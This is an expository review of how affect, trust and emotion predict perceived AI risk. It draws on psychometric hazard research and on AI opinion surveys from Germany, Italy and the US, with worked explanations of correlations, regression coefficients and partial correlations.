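# Affect, trust and emotion as predictors of perceived AI risk

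## How people judge technological dangers, and how surveys measure it

Perceived risk is a person's own judgment of how dangerous something is, as opposed to an estimate that an engineer or actuary calculates from accident records. Psychologists have measured it since the 1970s by asking people to rate hazards such as pesticides, surgery and nuclear power. Since the 2010s, psychologists and pollsters have asked similar questions about artificial intelligence (AI). They have repeatedly found that people who dislike AI, distrust the companies that build it or feel afraid of it tend to rate it as more dangerous. The methods for studying this pattern, and most of the explanations for it, come from the older research on hazards.

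### Dread and unknown risk

In 1978 Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues published "How Safe is Safe Enough?", the study that began the psychometric paradigm. Members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and their husbands judged 30 activities and technologies, from bicycles to nuclear power. They rated either the overall risk or the overall benefit of each one, then described the danger on nine seven-point scales. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable*, repeated the study in August 2013 with 75 Americans recruited online. The table gives the 2013 participants' average ratings of nuclear power and motor vehicles on the nine scales.

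| What the scale asks about | 1 means | 7 means | Nuclear power | Motor vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | voluntary | involuntary | 5.08 | 3.04 |
| Timing of the harm | immediate | delayed | 4.39 | 2.23 |
| Knowledge among those exposed | known precisely | not known | 3.59 | 2.14 |
| Knowledge in science | known precisely | not known | 2.47 | 2.15 |
| Control through skill or care | uncontrollable | controllable | 2.19 | 4.41 |
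| Age of the risk | new | old | 3.73 | 5.70 |
| Deaths | one at a time | many at once | 5.97 | 4.10 |
| Gut reaction | calm | great dread | 5.28 | 2.56 |
| Outcome of a mishap | certainly not fatal | certainly fatal | 5.71 | 4.68 |

The nine scales overlap a good deal. People who think a hazard could kill many at once usually also dread it and feel that no skill of their own would save them. Factor analysis, a statistical method that looks for a few dimensions behind many correlated ratings, reduced the nine scales to two dimensions, which accounted for 84% of the variation in 2013. These are unknown risk, which is how new, delayed and poorly understood a danger seems, and dread, which is how uncontrollable, catastrophic and frightening it seems. Nuclear power was an outlier on both in 1978. By 2013 it had dropped to tenth place on unknown risk, but people still dreaded it. They gave it an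 average risk score of 64, compared with 50 for motor vehicles, although cars kill and injure far more people every year.

These findings rest on average ratings, and the two factors describe differences between hazards. Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey (2025), in *The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies*, had 382 people rate 24 activities, including newer worries such as global warming and fake news on the internet. The average ratings again fell into dread and unknown risk, but individuals' ratings gave only modest support for the same structure. Dread therefore explains fairly well why people see nuclear power as riskier than bicycles. It is less certain whether dread also explains why one person worries about nuclear power more than another does, and a survey that compares people's opinions of a single technology, such as AI, measures this second kind of difference.

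### The affect heuristic

*The affect heuristic* (Slovic, Finucane and colleagues, 2007) describes affect as the quality of "goodness" or "badness" a person feels something has. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposed that people judge risk by consulting this overall feeling, which takes less effort than weighing the pros and cons. In one experiment, students read a short passage on the good safety record of nuclear power. Their average rating of its risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and their rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, even though the passage did not mention benefits. The proposed reason for the rise is that the passage had made them like nuclear power a little more.

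### What the words mean in a questionnaire

Valence is how negative or positive a feeling is, and surveys usually measure it with a rating scale. Psychologists distinguish valence from discrete emotions, such as fear, anger or hope, because emotions with the same valence can influence judgments in different ways. Lu, Efendić and Feldman's *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments*, a replication of a 2001 study, therefore examines each emotion separately. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, by Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), also distinguishes integral feelings, which are caused by the thing being judged, from incidental ones, which carry over from something unrelated. In a judgment about AI, alarm at a news story about an AI system is integral, while gloom after a bad night's sleep is incidental.

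Trust is harder to define. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, adopt a common definition, a readiness to accept vulnerability because of "positive expectations of the intentions or behaviors of another". Their questionnaire has one item on competence (how much confidence people have in the authorities that regulate a hazard) and another on benevolence (how motivated those authorities are to prevent harm). But Maxim, Mazzocchi and colleagues (2021), in *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication*, a literature review for the European Food Safety Authority, found no consistent definition of trust and confidence. With AI, it also matters whom people trust. Trust in developers is the belief that the companies building AI are competent and honest and put safety first. A person may trust developers while distrusting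 the government, or trust the government while distrusting developers.

Familiarity is how much a person has used, encountered or learned about AI. Someone can use a chatbot every day without coming across an argument that AI might be catastrophic, so surveys need a separate measure of exposure to such arguments.

The meaning of perceived risk depends on how the question is worded. Fox-Glassman and Weber told participants to think about the risk of dying and to leave benefits aside. Pauer and colleagues asked how risky each item was for the respondent's country as a whole, so people could consider how likely harm is, how bad it would be, or some mix of the two. A cleaner design measures expectancy separately by having people rate how likely a stated development is to happen, as a German study of 71 AI scenarios did. Catastrophe belief, the belief that AI is likely to cause human extinction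 or a comparably severe and lasting disaster, is narrower still.

### Reading the coefficients

Results in this field are often reported as a correlation, r, which runs from -1 to 1 and shows how closely two measures move together. In the 1978 study, the correlation between dread and perceived risk across the 30 hazards was 0.64. Its square, 0.41, is the share of variation that the two sets of ratings have in common. Squaring is useful because it shows how little variation two measures share when their correlation is moderate. An r of 0.3, for example, corresponds to 9%.

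A regression relates an outcome to several predictors at once. The standardized coefficient for a predictor, β, is the change in the outcome, in standard deviations, that goes with a one-standard-deviation increase in that predictor while the others stay fixed. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average. Suppose each extra point of trust on a seven-point scale goes with a risk rating 0.3 points lower, and the standard deviation is 1.5 points for trust and 1.8 for risk. Then β is -0.3 × 1.5 / 1.8, or -0.25. A person whose trust is one standard deviation above average would rate the risk 0.25 standard deviations, or 0.45 points, lower than a person with average trust.

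Some papers use the symbol β for coefficients in raw units. Fox-Glassman and Weber list 14.7 for controllability, meaning 14.7 points of perceived risk for each point on the controllability scale. A predictor's coefficient can also change greatly when other predictors are held fixed. In their 2013 data, dread correlated strongly with perceived risk on its own, but it was not a significant predictor once the regression included the other eight scales. The scales overlap so heavily that dread explained little that the others did not. A small β for fear in an AI survey that also measures dislike and distrust may have the same cause.

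### Six predictions for AI

Carried over to AI, the research on hazards suggests the following:

1. People who dislike AI perceive more risk in it.
2. Perceived risk and perceived benefit run opposite, so that people who see more of one see less of the other.
3. Trust in those who manage AI lowers perceived risk, most of all among people who know little about it.
4. Fear and dread raise perceived risk.
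5. Familiarity lowers perceived risk.
6. For the most dreaded outcomes, feeling follows how bad the outcome would be more than how likely it is.

These predictions are not equally well supported. Predictions 1 and 2 have experimental support, though the evidence is stronger for the link between risk and benefit than for affect as its cause. In a study with 54 Australian students, Finucane and colleagues correlated ratings of risk and benefit for each of 23 items. The average correlation was -0.12 when students had no time pressure and -0.37 when they had about five seconds per item, which fits the idea that people rely on a shortcut when hurried. Efendić and colleagues repeated the earlier experiment that used passages about nuclear power, this time with 1,552 Americans and Britons. Messages that risk was high lowered ratings of benefit, and messages that risk was low raised them. Messages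 that benefits were high lowered ratings of risk, but messages that benefits were low did not raise them. Efendić and colleagues point out that neither their study nor the original showed that feelings cause the effect. Participants may just take "risky" to mean "bad" and "beneficial" to mean "good".

The inverse relation also seems to depend on whether the same people rate both risk and benefit. Fox-Glassman and Weber had one group judge risks and another judge benefits, and found no relation across their 30 hazards (an r squared of 0.005). Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey had every participant judge both, and found a very strong inverse relation in the individual data. The lists of hazards also differed, so the comparison is not clean. Still, it suggests that the inverse relation arises within each person's answers, so it should be easy to detect in an AI survey where each respondent gives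 both ratings.

Newer evidence casts some doubt on the second half of prediction 3, which is based on a 2000 study by Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich. They had 90 students rate 25 hazards and found that trust in authorities was associated with lower perceived risk only when people felt they knew little about a hazard. Pauer and colleagues contradicted that finding with data from 1,070 people on 33 hazards, which they finished collecting after May 2022. Their exploratory analyses, which they had not preregistered, suggested that people may rely on trust when they have experienced a hazard themselves and feel they have too little control over it. This is plausible for AI, since few people feel they have much say over it, but it needs its own test.

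Prediction 4 can come true too easily, because a question about dread is already partly a question about danger. Prediction 5 has mixed support even among the older hazards. In the 2013 data, newer hazards scored as riskier, by 14.4 points for each point on the scale, but so did hazards whose dangers were well known to the people exposed to them, by 17.3 points. Handguns, smoking and fire fighting, which are all well understood, ranked near the top for risk. Being used to a hazard and knowing what harm it can do are different kinds of familiarity, and they may have opposite effects on perceived risk.

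Prediction 6 draws on the "risk as feelings" hypothesis, named after a 2001 review by George Loewenstein, Elke Weber and colleagues. On this view, people's feelings respond to how they picture an outcome, and they picture a disaster in much the same way whether its chance is one in a hundred or one in ten thousand. Nuclear power's high score compared with cars fits the hypothesis but does not establish it, because people may also have wrong beliefs about the numbers. A survey that combines likelihood and severity into one rating of "risk" cannot test the hypothesis.

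### What the AI studies cover

Several reviews have mapped the research on AI, and they broadly agree. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (Krieger, Bouder and colleagues, 2025) examined 64 studies of narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks. Most of these studies came from Asia and North America and dealt with health, consumer behavior or finance. Familiarity, trust and privacy stood out as influences on perceived risk, and gender and political orientation were complicating factors. Many studies describe who worries, but the review found little systematic research on how people form these perceptions, and few studies follow the worry as it develops.

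*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviews a larger set of 251 academic papers, polls and industry reports published between 2011 and early 2025. More than half dated from 2023 or 2024. The United States led here with 28.3% of the items, followed by Germany (9.6%), the United Kingdom (9.2%) and China (8.4%). This distribution looks more Western than that in the review of narrow AI, probably because the two teams used different search terms and counted different kinds of publication. About 39% of the items concerned AI in general, and security and healthcare were the largest specific domains.

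Nearly 60% of those 251 items relied on surveys, and 12.4% used survey experiments, in which researchers give groups different information and compare their answers. Li and Li (2024), in *Types and evolution of public risk perception of Artificial Intelligence*, likewise report that the literature relies mostly on limited samples, questionnaires and psychological scales. Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025), in *What Does the Public Think About AI*, found few good tracking studies, which repeat the same questions over the years, and very little research from the Global South. The typical study is thus a one-time questionnaire, which can show that distrust and perceived risk go together but cannot easily show which came first.

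Surveys about AI ask about feelings less than one would expect. Dreksler and colleagues drew on a database of about 1,800 questions from 218 studies conducted between 2014 and 2023. In the database's public opinion surveys, the vast majority of questions asked what people know or believe about AI, and only a small minority asked about emotion. Trust gets much more attention. In the papers that Biały and colleagues collected, the word "trust" appears more than a hundred times per paper on average, although only about a tenth of the papers are specifically about it.

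Even fewer of the studies in these reviews asked people whether AI might cause extinction or a comparable disaster. Most asked about AI that people might meet at a hospital, a bank or a workplace, or about "AI" with no further description. Biały and colleagues remark with some surprise that artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, was "almost absent" from the empirical work they found up to March 2025. In studies that did not ask about catastrophe, a respondent who called AI "very risky" may have had a lost job or a leaked medical record in mind.

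## General feelings about AI and ratings of its risks

In AI surveys that ask about both, liking AI and seeing it as risky are usually linked, in some surveys very closely. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) gives detailed figures from a survey of 1,100 adults in Germany with a median age of 51. Each person rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years, from "improves our health" to "destroys humanity". The paper dates from December 2024, so the answers are from that year or earlier.

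Participants used six-point scales to rate whether the development in each statement would happen (expectancy), how risky it was, how useful it was (benefit), and whether it was negative or positive (valence). The researchers converted the answers to a range from -100 to +100, where zero is neutral. The table shows average ratings for nine of the statements.

| Development within ten years | Risk | Valence | Benefit | Expectancy |
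|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminals misuse AI | 68.4 | -66.1 | -27.0 | 67.7 |
| AI destroys humanity | 42.3 | -43.4 | -29.4 | -19.8 |
| AI judges legal cases | 64.6 | -43.3 | -26.0 | -28.7 |
| AI decides on important loans | 42.1 | -32.9 | -13.4 | 35.7 |
| AI creates many jobs | 29.0 | -4.9 | 2.0 | -30.5 |
| AI drives cars on its own | 36.1 | 3.6 | 22.3 | 68.9 |
| AI is humorous | -22.5 | 9.6 | -6.9 | -18.0 |
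| AI diagnoses illnesses | 20.9 | 16.0 | 32.3 | 47.0 |
| AI improves people's health | 5.2 | 23.8 | 31.1 | 19.7 |
| *Average of all 71* | 34.7 | -19.7 | -5.2 | 12.7 |

Participants saw some risk in nearly every statement. On average, they placed even "creates many jobs" on the risky side of the scale, and only 16 of the 71 statements had a positive average valence. These averages depend on the choice of statements, many of which describe unpleasant developments, so the relations between the scales are more informative.

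Across the 71 statements, perceived risk correlates -0.80 with valence and -0.52 with benefit. Across the 1,100 people, with each person's ratings averaged over 15 statements, the correlations are -0.75 and -0.64, so perceived risk and valence share about 56% of their variation. Age, gender and two measures of how ready people felt to use new technology and AI explained only 5.9% of the variation in perceived risk across people.

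Haste may explain some of this strength. Participants made 75 ratings, including 15 on a fifth scale, and answered several personality questionnaires in a median of 9.8 minutes, which leaves less than eight seconds per rating. The Australian students in Finucane and colleagues' experiment also showed a stronger inverse relation between risk and benefit when they had to hurry. Brauner and colleagues say that their method captures quick impressions rather than careful assessments.

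### Comparing statements and comparing people

A correlation across statements can differ from a correlation across people, even when both are calculated from the same answers. In this invented example, three people rate three uses of AI from 1 to 6. The first number in each cell is the risk rating and the second is the valence rating, where 6 is the most positive.

| | Medical diagnoses | Teaching | Loan decisions | Person's average |
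|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petra | 1 / 4 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 2 | 2 / 3 |
| Jonas | 2 / 5 | 3 / 4 | 4 / 3 | 3 / 4 |
| Aylin | 3 / 6 | 4 / 5 | 5 / 4 | 4 / 5 |
| *Statement's average* | 2 / 5 | 3 / 4 | 4 / 3 | |

In the bottom row, which compares uses of AI, risk rises from 2 to 4 while valence falls from 5 to 3, so the correlation across statements is -1. All three people like the riskier uses less. In the last column, which compares people, risk and valence rise together, so the correlation across people is +1. Aylin, who has high expectations of AI, finds it both riskier and more appealing than Petra does.

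Prediction 1 is about people, so in the German data it is tested by the correlation across people (-0.75), not the one across statements (-0.80). The two correlations did not have to be similar. The correlation across statements also depends on which statements the researchers chose. Including more statements about dangerous but very useful developments, for example, would have weakened it. The choice of statements has less effect on the correlation across people, but it still has some, because someone who happened to be given grim statements would have a higher average for risk and a lower one for valence. The average risk ratings of the 71 statements have a standard deviation of about 19 points, so chance differences in which statements a person was given would shift their average by only four or five points.

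The correlations across people fit the affect heuristic well. If people based both their risk and benefit ratings on how much they like AI, and nothing else connected the two, the correlation between risk and benefit should equal the product of their correlations with valence. Across people, this product is -0.75 × 0.87, or -0.65, close to the observed -0.64. Across statements, it is -0.80 × 0.90, or -0.72, considerably stronger than the observed -0.52. People therefore seem to differ mainly in one general attitude toward AI, while the risk and benefit ratings of particular developments can vary more independently. However, a habit of ticking the favorable end of every scale would produce the same match across people, so the match does not prove that feelings drive the ratings.

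Brauner and colleagues used risk and benefit to predict valence in a regression across statements. The β was -0.49 for risk and 0.67 for benefit, and together the two explained 96.5% of the variation in valence. The affect heuristic has the opposite order, with feeling coming before judgments of risk and benefit, but these correlations fit either order.

The 96.5% is high partly because each statement's score averages about 230 people's ratings, which cancels out individual differences. A similar regression across people explained 82% of the variance. The researchers conclude that benefits shape attitudes to AI more than risks do, but the wording of the scales may explain some of the difference, since "useful" is closer in meaning to "positive" than "low risk" is.

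### Riskier but not likelier

Participants in the study rated the developments they disliked as riskier, but not as more likely to happen. Across the 71 statements, the correlation between valence and expectancy is only 0.05. The correlation between risk and expectancy is only 0.15, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. For example, AI judges and misuse by criminals scored almost the same for risk (64.6 and 68.4), yet participants firmly expected the misuse and doubted that AI would administer justice.

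If people who dislike AI rate it as very risky in a survey, they may expect it to cause harm, or they may just object strongly to something they think will never happen, so a high risk rating shouldn't be read as a forecast.

This comparison of statements shows that the public as a whole did not expect disliked developments more than liked ones, but it does not show whether the people who dislike AI most also give the highest odds of harm. Across people, valence and expectancy correlate only 0.04, but this doesn't answer the question because each person's average mixes good and bad developments. Someone hostile to AI might think it likely that AI will escape human control and unlikely that it will improve health, and those two answers would cancel out. A proper test would correlate valence with expectancy for the harmful statements alone.

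### What a "low-risk" to "high-risk" scale measures

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025), a companion paper, gives the exact questions. Participants rated the risk of each development "for yourself personally", which they could easily take to mean the risk if the development happened. This could explain why the risk scale might not track how likely a development is. For example, a person might consider how likely an AI judge would be to treat them unfairly, and how bad that would be, without asking whether there will ever be AI judges. Their rating would then depend partly on the probability of harm if the development happened, which the expectancy scale does not measure.

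The word "personally" seems to have had little effect on the risk ratings. The fifth scale measured perceived harm to society, and it correlated 0.93 with personal risk, so the researchers left it out of the analysis. *Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (2024), which used the same design in Germany and China, dropped its question on societal risk for the same reason. People may see their own fate and society's as closely connected, or they may give each statement one overall rating regardless of how the question is worded.

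The rating of "AI destroys humanity" suggests that the scale does not measure severity alone. Nothing on the list is worse, yet its risk score of 42.3 is well below the 58.0 for AI that decides on hiring and firing. Some participants probably lowered their rating because they thought extinction unlikely. The valence ratings are even stranger, because participants were told to assume that the development comes true and still judged the end of humanity less negative on average (-43.4) than misuse by criminals (-66.1). This is unlikely to have been their considered view. Perhaps many people did not take the statement seriously and gave a mild answer, or clicked through it quickly. Either way, the scale seems to mix severity, likelihood and dislike in proportions that vary between statements.

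Researchers can measure severity, likelihood and concern separately by changing the question. To isolate severity, *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) had participants describe the negative effects of a particular use of AI, then rate how harmful it would be if it had those effects. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to rate severity and likelihood separately and to name the three areas of risk that concerned them most. Even among these experts, concern and perceived severity sometimes differed. Weapons and cyberattacks ranked near the top for both, but overreliance on AI and unsafe use of it ranked eighth of 24 for concern and twentieth for severity.

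### How AI experts weigh risk against benefit

For the companion paper, *Charting the AI perception gap* (*AI & Society*, April 2026), Brauner and colleagues gave the same statements to 119 academic AI experts. The data are from August 2025 or earlier.

| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Average expectancy | 12.7 | 25.2 |
| Average risk | 34.7 | 19.3 |
| Average benefit | -5.2 | 15.3 |
| Average valence | -19.7 | -4.0 |
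| *Across people:* risk and valence (r) | -0.75 | -0.42 |
| risk and benefit (r) | -0.64 | -0.30 |
| expectancy and valence (r) | 0.04 | 0.39 |
| coefficients for risk / benefit in predicting valence | -0.36 / 0.70 | -0.20 / 0.62 |
| *Across statements:* risk and valence (r) | -0.80 | -0.75 |
| risk and benefit (r) | -0.52 | -0.53 |
| expectancy and valence (r) | 0.05 | 0.27 |
| coefficients for risk / benefit in predicting valence | -0.50 / 0.71 | -0.48 / 0.80 |

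On average, the experts saw less risk and more benefit than the public did and expected more of the developments to happen, though they were still slightly negative overall. But they rated AI that writes the news, favors certain groups of people or watches public behavior as riskier than the public did. They rated self-driving cars as much safer (-11.1, against 36.1 for the public). Each statement has only about 25 expert ratings, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

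Brauner and colleagues conclude that experts give risk less weight relative to benefit. The comparison across people supports this conclusion, since the coefficient for benefit is about three times the coefficient for risk among experts and about twice among the public. Across statements, though, risk has almost the same coefficient in both groups. Both groups dislike the riskier developments about equally, but a person's general level of worry predicts how positive they are toward AI much less well among experts than among the public. An expert can apparently consider AI quite risky and still be glad of it, as Aylin does in the invented example, but few members of the public answered this way.

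Among experts, but not the public, those with a more positive view of AI also expected more of the 71 developments to happen. People who believe strongly in AI's abilities may choose to work on it, or experts may expect what they hope for. The figures are consistent with either explanation.

The experts were also not a random sample. The researchers wrote to about 450 people from their own networks and from lists of recent authors and speakers, and asked them to forward the invitation. Of the 119 experts in the final sample, 77 were from Germany, and 11 described their knowledge of AI as basic. The experts answered in English and the public in German. Extending the comparison to the staff of the leading AI companies would be a mistake, because it covers mostly European researchers who were willing to fill in the survey.

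### Social risk and social value

The link is much weaker in earlier work from Italy. *Artificial Intelligence in the Eyes of Society* (Gabbiadini, Durante and colleagues, 2024) reported two online surveys, with data from about 2023. The smaller one had 291 participants, most of them young and from European countries such as Poland, Portugal and the UK. They answered three questions about AI's social risk (covering AI in general, privacy and society) and three about its social value (covering society, progress and living standards). Perceived risk and perceived value correlated at -0.31 across people, so they shared less than 10% of their variation, compared with about 41% for risk and benefit in the German study.

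Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. The Italian questionnaire let people say both that AI threatens privacy and that it raises living standards, which are easy views to hold together. The German participants rated risk and benefit one after the other for each of 15 statements, so any general attitude or answering habit had many chances to affect the results. The samples also differed in age and nationality. Both studies support the direction of Prediction 2, but they don't give a single estimate of how strong the inverse relation is.

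In the larger survey, 399 Americans and Britons rated 25 applications of AI, such as voice assistants, targeted advertising and assisted surgery. Risk and value had a correlation of -0.57 across applications, close to the German figure of -0.52 across statements. The article's text describes a negative relation across people, but its table shows a correlation of +0.20, so this result is best set aside.

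The article's best-known finding should also be treated with caution. The article lists assisted surgery, medical diagnostics and drug combination as the riskiest group, and political propaganda chatbots as very valuable and nearly harmless. The researchers were surprised by the medical result and suggested that patients miss human contact. A simpler explanation is that someone swapped the labels for risk and value. With the labels reversed, propaganda chatbots would be the riskiest application and surgery one of the most valuable, as one would expect. This would also match the German survey, where medical diagnosis had the highest benefit score of all 71 statements and a below-average risk score. Swapped labels would not affect the correlation of -0.57, because a correlation is the same whichever variable comes first.

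### From ratings to willingness to use AI

In two online studies reported in *Using artificial intelligence (AI)?*, Schwesig, Brich and colleagues (2023) found that people's combined perception of risk and opportunity was positively correlated with how likely they said they were to use AI applications. One study had 246 participants, and the other had 495 who matched the population in age and gender. Willingness to use AI also varied across medicine, transport, media and psychology. Because the main result combines risk and opportunity, it cannot show which matters more.

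More recent work from China treats them separately. *Benefit–Risk Perceptions and Public GenAI Acceptance* reports three parallel survey experiments from 2026 on generative AI, which produces text or images. People who found the technology useful and easy to use accepted it more, while each of three risk scenarios lowered acceptance. A scenario about losing personal property lowered it most, followed by one about losses to social welfare and then one about technical and ethical conflicts.

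In *Ethical concerns toward medical artificial intelligence and acceptance intentions*, higher perceived risk went with a *more* favorable attitude to medical AI, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. They suggest that people accept known dangers when the possible benefit to their health is large. They also warn that their model contains several closely related measures, which can change the sign of a coefficient. This happens in the German data. Across statements, developments rated as more useful are also rated as less risky (r = -0.52), but predicting risk from benefit and valence together, using the published correlations, makes the coefficient for benefit positive. If people like two developments equally well, the more useful one has to seem riskier, or they would like it better. The medical result may reflect a real trade-off in people's minds, or it may come from what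 the model held fixed.

### Asking about the feeling itself

The German valence scale is an indirect measure of affect. Respondents rate whether a development would be positive or negative, which they can do by thinking about its consequences without feeling much. Some studies measure feelings more directly. In *Why (not) use AI?*, participants first report how the growing presence of AI in their lives and in society makes them feel, then answer the same question again after reasoning about a particular use. Comparing the two answers can show whether the reasoning changed their feelings.

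*Use Intention of AI Applications*, a 2023 conference abstract by Potinteu, describes a survey of 450 people about AI in health, elder care, driving, data processing and art. The survey used a new scale for people's social and emotional perception of AI, along with measures of knowledge and of risk and opportunity. These new measures were better predictors of the intention to use AI than trust and familiarity were. The abstract reports them together, so it is unclear how much feeling alone contributed.

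Babiker, Basel Almourad and colleagues (2026), in *Do emotions matter in AI?*, measured emotional response directly and tested whether it connects perceived risk to trust. In the Arab sample, emotional response partially mediated the relation in every scenario, meaning that part of the statistical link between risk and trust ran through people's emotions. The model assumes that people first judge the risk, then react emotionally, and then decide how far to trust the system. Brauner and colleagues' regression also treats feeling as a result of perceived risk.

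## Trust in developers, governments and AI systems

Babiker and colleagues' model treats perceived risk as a predictor of trust. Prediction 3 reverses this order, with people who trust those in charge of AI seeing less risk in it, especially when they know little about the technology. Any test of this prediction has to specify whom or what people trust, because a company could release a dangerous system to beat a competitor, a government could fail to stop it, and a system could go wrong even if both had done their best. Many surveys, however, measure only "trust in AI".

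### How much Americans trust companies and governments

An early survey, which Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe published in 2019, asked 2,000 US adults in June 2018 whom they trusted to develop AI. Respondents trusted university researchers and the US military most, and Facebook least.

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026 for *Americans and AI 2026*. The table gives the percentage with little or no confidence in the government and in companies. The figures by party come from Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*, and each party includes people who lean toward it.

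| Little or no confidence in | Year | All | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government to regulate AI effectively | 2024 | 62% | 70% | 54% |
| | 2026 | 67% | 61% | 74% |
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 2024 | 59% | 60% | 59% |
| | 2026 | 59% | 53% | 65% |

The overall figure for companies stayed the same because Republicans became more confident and Democrats less. Confidence in the government changed more. President Trump returned to office between the two surveys, and Democrats' distrust rose by 20 points while Republicans' fell by nine. People's trust in the government with AI seems to depend partly on who runs it.

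Trust in AI itself is about as low. A YouGov (2026) poll, also from February, found that 58% of Americans trusted AI not much or not at all. Trust in company leaders is even lower, at least among young adults. Wilkins (2026), in *Young People Hate AI CEOs So Passionately*, reports on a CNBC poll of more than 1,000 Americans aged 18 to 34, published in August 2026. In it, 69% did not trust Sam Altman of OpenAI to act responsibly on AI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft was the most trusted of the nine executives, at only 35%. Ludwig (2026), in *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders*, reports the same lack of confidence among US adults generally.

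People also seem to doubt the motives behind AI more than its abilities. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 US adults about generative AI in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. Almost half (48.8%) agreed that these systems can produce reliable content, but only 28.9% agreed that their design serves the public's best interest.

### Three kinds of trust in the AIMS survey

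These polls measure how much trust there is, but they don't show whether people who trust more also worry less. Testing that requires measuring trust and perceived risk in the same people. Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025) did this in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, using the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which 1,099 US adults answered between May and July 2023.

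Their measure of perceived risk averages respondents' ratings of four statements, each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). One is "AI is likely to cause human extinction". The other three are that robots or AIs may be harmful to the respondent personally, to people in the USA and to future generations. The table shows how each kind of trust correlates with this average.

| Kind of trust | What the questions cover | Correlation with perceived risk |
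|---|---|---|
| AI systems | Trust in chatbots, large language models, robots and game-playing AI | -0.43 |
| Industry | Trust in companies; whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits; whether the creators of an AI can control all current and future versions of it | -0.39 |
| Government, one question | Trust in governments as a part of AI systems | -0.31 |
| Government, three questions | The same question, plus two on whether governments have the power to regulate AI | -0.12 |

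All four correlations are negative, which is consistent with the first half of prediction 3. They are also much weaker than the correlation between risk and valence in the German survey (-0.75). Trust in industry and perceived risk share about 15% of their variation, and some of this comes from overlap between the questions. For example, whether someone believes that developers can control every future version of an AI partly determines how they answer the question about extinction.

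The two results for government differ because people can believe a government has power without trusting it. Respondents rated their trust in governments at 3.09 out of 7 on average, lower than their trust in companies or any type of AI. Yet they mostly agreed that governments have the power to regulate AI, with averages of 4.79 and 4.84 on the two questions. Adding these questions weakens the link with perceived risk because a person who thinks the government could control AI but won't has little reason to feel safe.

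Agreement with the four risk statements also varied, from 3.86 for extinction, just below the midpoint of 4, to 5.07 for harm to future generations. Because extinction makes up only a quarter of the index, these correlations mostly reflect more general worries about harm.

### Holding trust in AI systems fixed

People who trust AI companies usually trust AI systems too. In the AIMS data the two correlate at 0.67, so the link between trust in industry and perceived risk could partly reflect how people feel about the systems. A partial correlation estimates how closely two measures move together among people who have the same score on a third. It needs only the three ordinary correlations:

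1. Multiply the correlation between the two kinds of trust by the correlation between trust in AI systems and risk: 0.67 × -0.43 = -0.29. This is how strongly trust in industry would correlate with risk if the two were connected only through trust in AI systems.
2. Subtract this from the observed correlation: -0.39 - (-0.29) = -0.10.
3. Work out how much variation trust in AI systems leaves unexplained. For trust in industry it is 1 - 0.67², or 0.55. For perceived risk it is 1 - 0.43², or 0.82. The square root of 0.55 × 0.82 is 0.67 (the match with the first correlation is a coincidence).
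4. Divide the result of step 2 by this number: -0.10 / 0.67 = -0.15.

When trust in AI systems is held constant, the correlation between trust in industry and perceived risk shrinks from -0.39 to -0.15, and the variation they share drops from about 15% to about 2%. The correlation between trust in AI systems and perceived risk falls less, from -0.43 to -0.25, when trust in industry is held constant. Trust in governments has almost no correlation with perceived risk (about 0.01) once both other kinds of trust are held constant.

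Trust in companies may affect perceived risk more than its partial correlation of -0.15, with trust in the AI system held fixed, suggests. This depends on why the two kinds of trust go together. If people trust ChatGPT because they trust OpenAI, and therefore see little danger in it, holding trust in the system fixed would hide most of the effect of trust in the company. Alternatively, people who like AI may give favorable answers about its makers, its products and its dangers alike. The partial correlation would be the same in both cases.

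### Support for slowing down or banning AI

Bullock and colleagues also asked people about AI policy. Three statements concerned slowing AI development through public campaigns or government regulation, and three concerned bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centers large enough to train it, and on sentient AI. They predicted support for each policy first from the three kinds of trust, then from trust and perceived risk together. The table gives the standardized coefficients (β), with demographics and exposure to AI held fixed.

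| | Slowing, trust only | Slowing, with risk added | Banning, trust only | Banning, with risk added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in government (three questions) | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.12 |
| Trust in industry | -0.27 | -0.14 | -0.11 | 0.05 |
| Trust in AI systems | -0.37 | -0.18 | -0.39 | -0.16 |
| Perceived risk | | 0.49 | | 0.59 |
| *Variation explained* | 28% | 46% | 20% | 46% |

Perceived risk predicts support for both policies better than any kind of trust does. Adding it to the models of support for slowing AI roughly halves the coefficients for trust in industry and trust in AI systems. When it is added to the models of support for bans, trust in industry no longer has a significant link to that support. This would happen if people who distrust AI companies see more danger in AI and want bans for that reason. It would also happen if people who already want bans say that AI is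 dangerous because that is the obvious argument for one.

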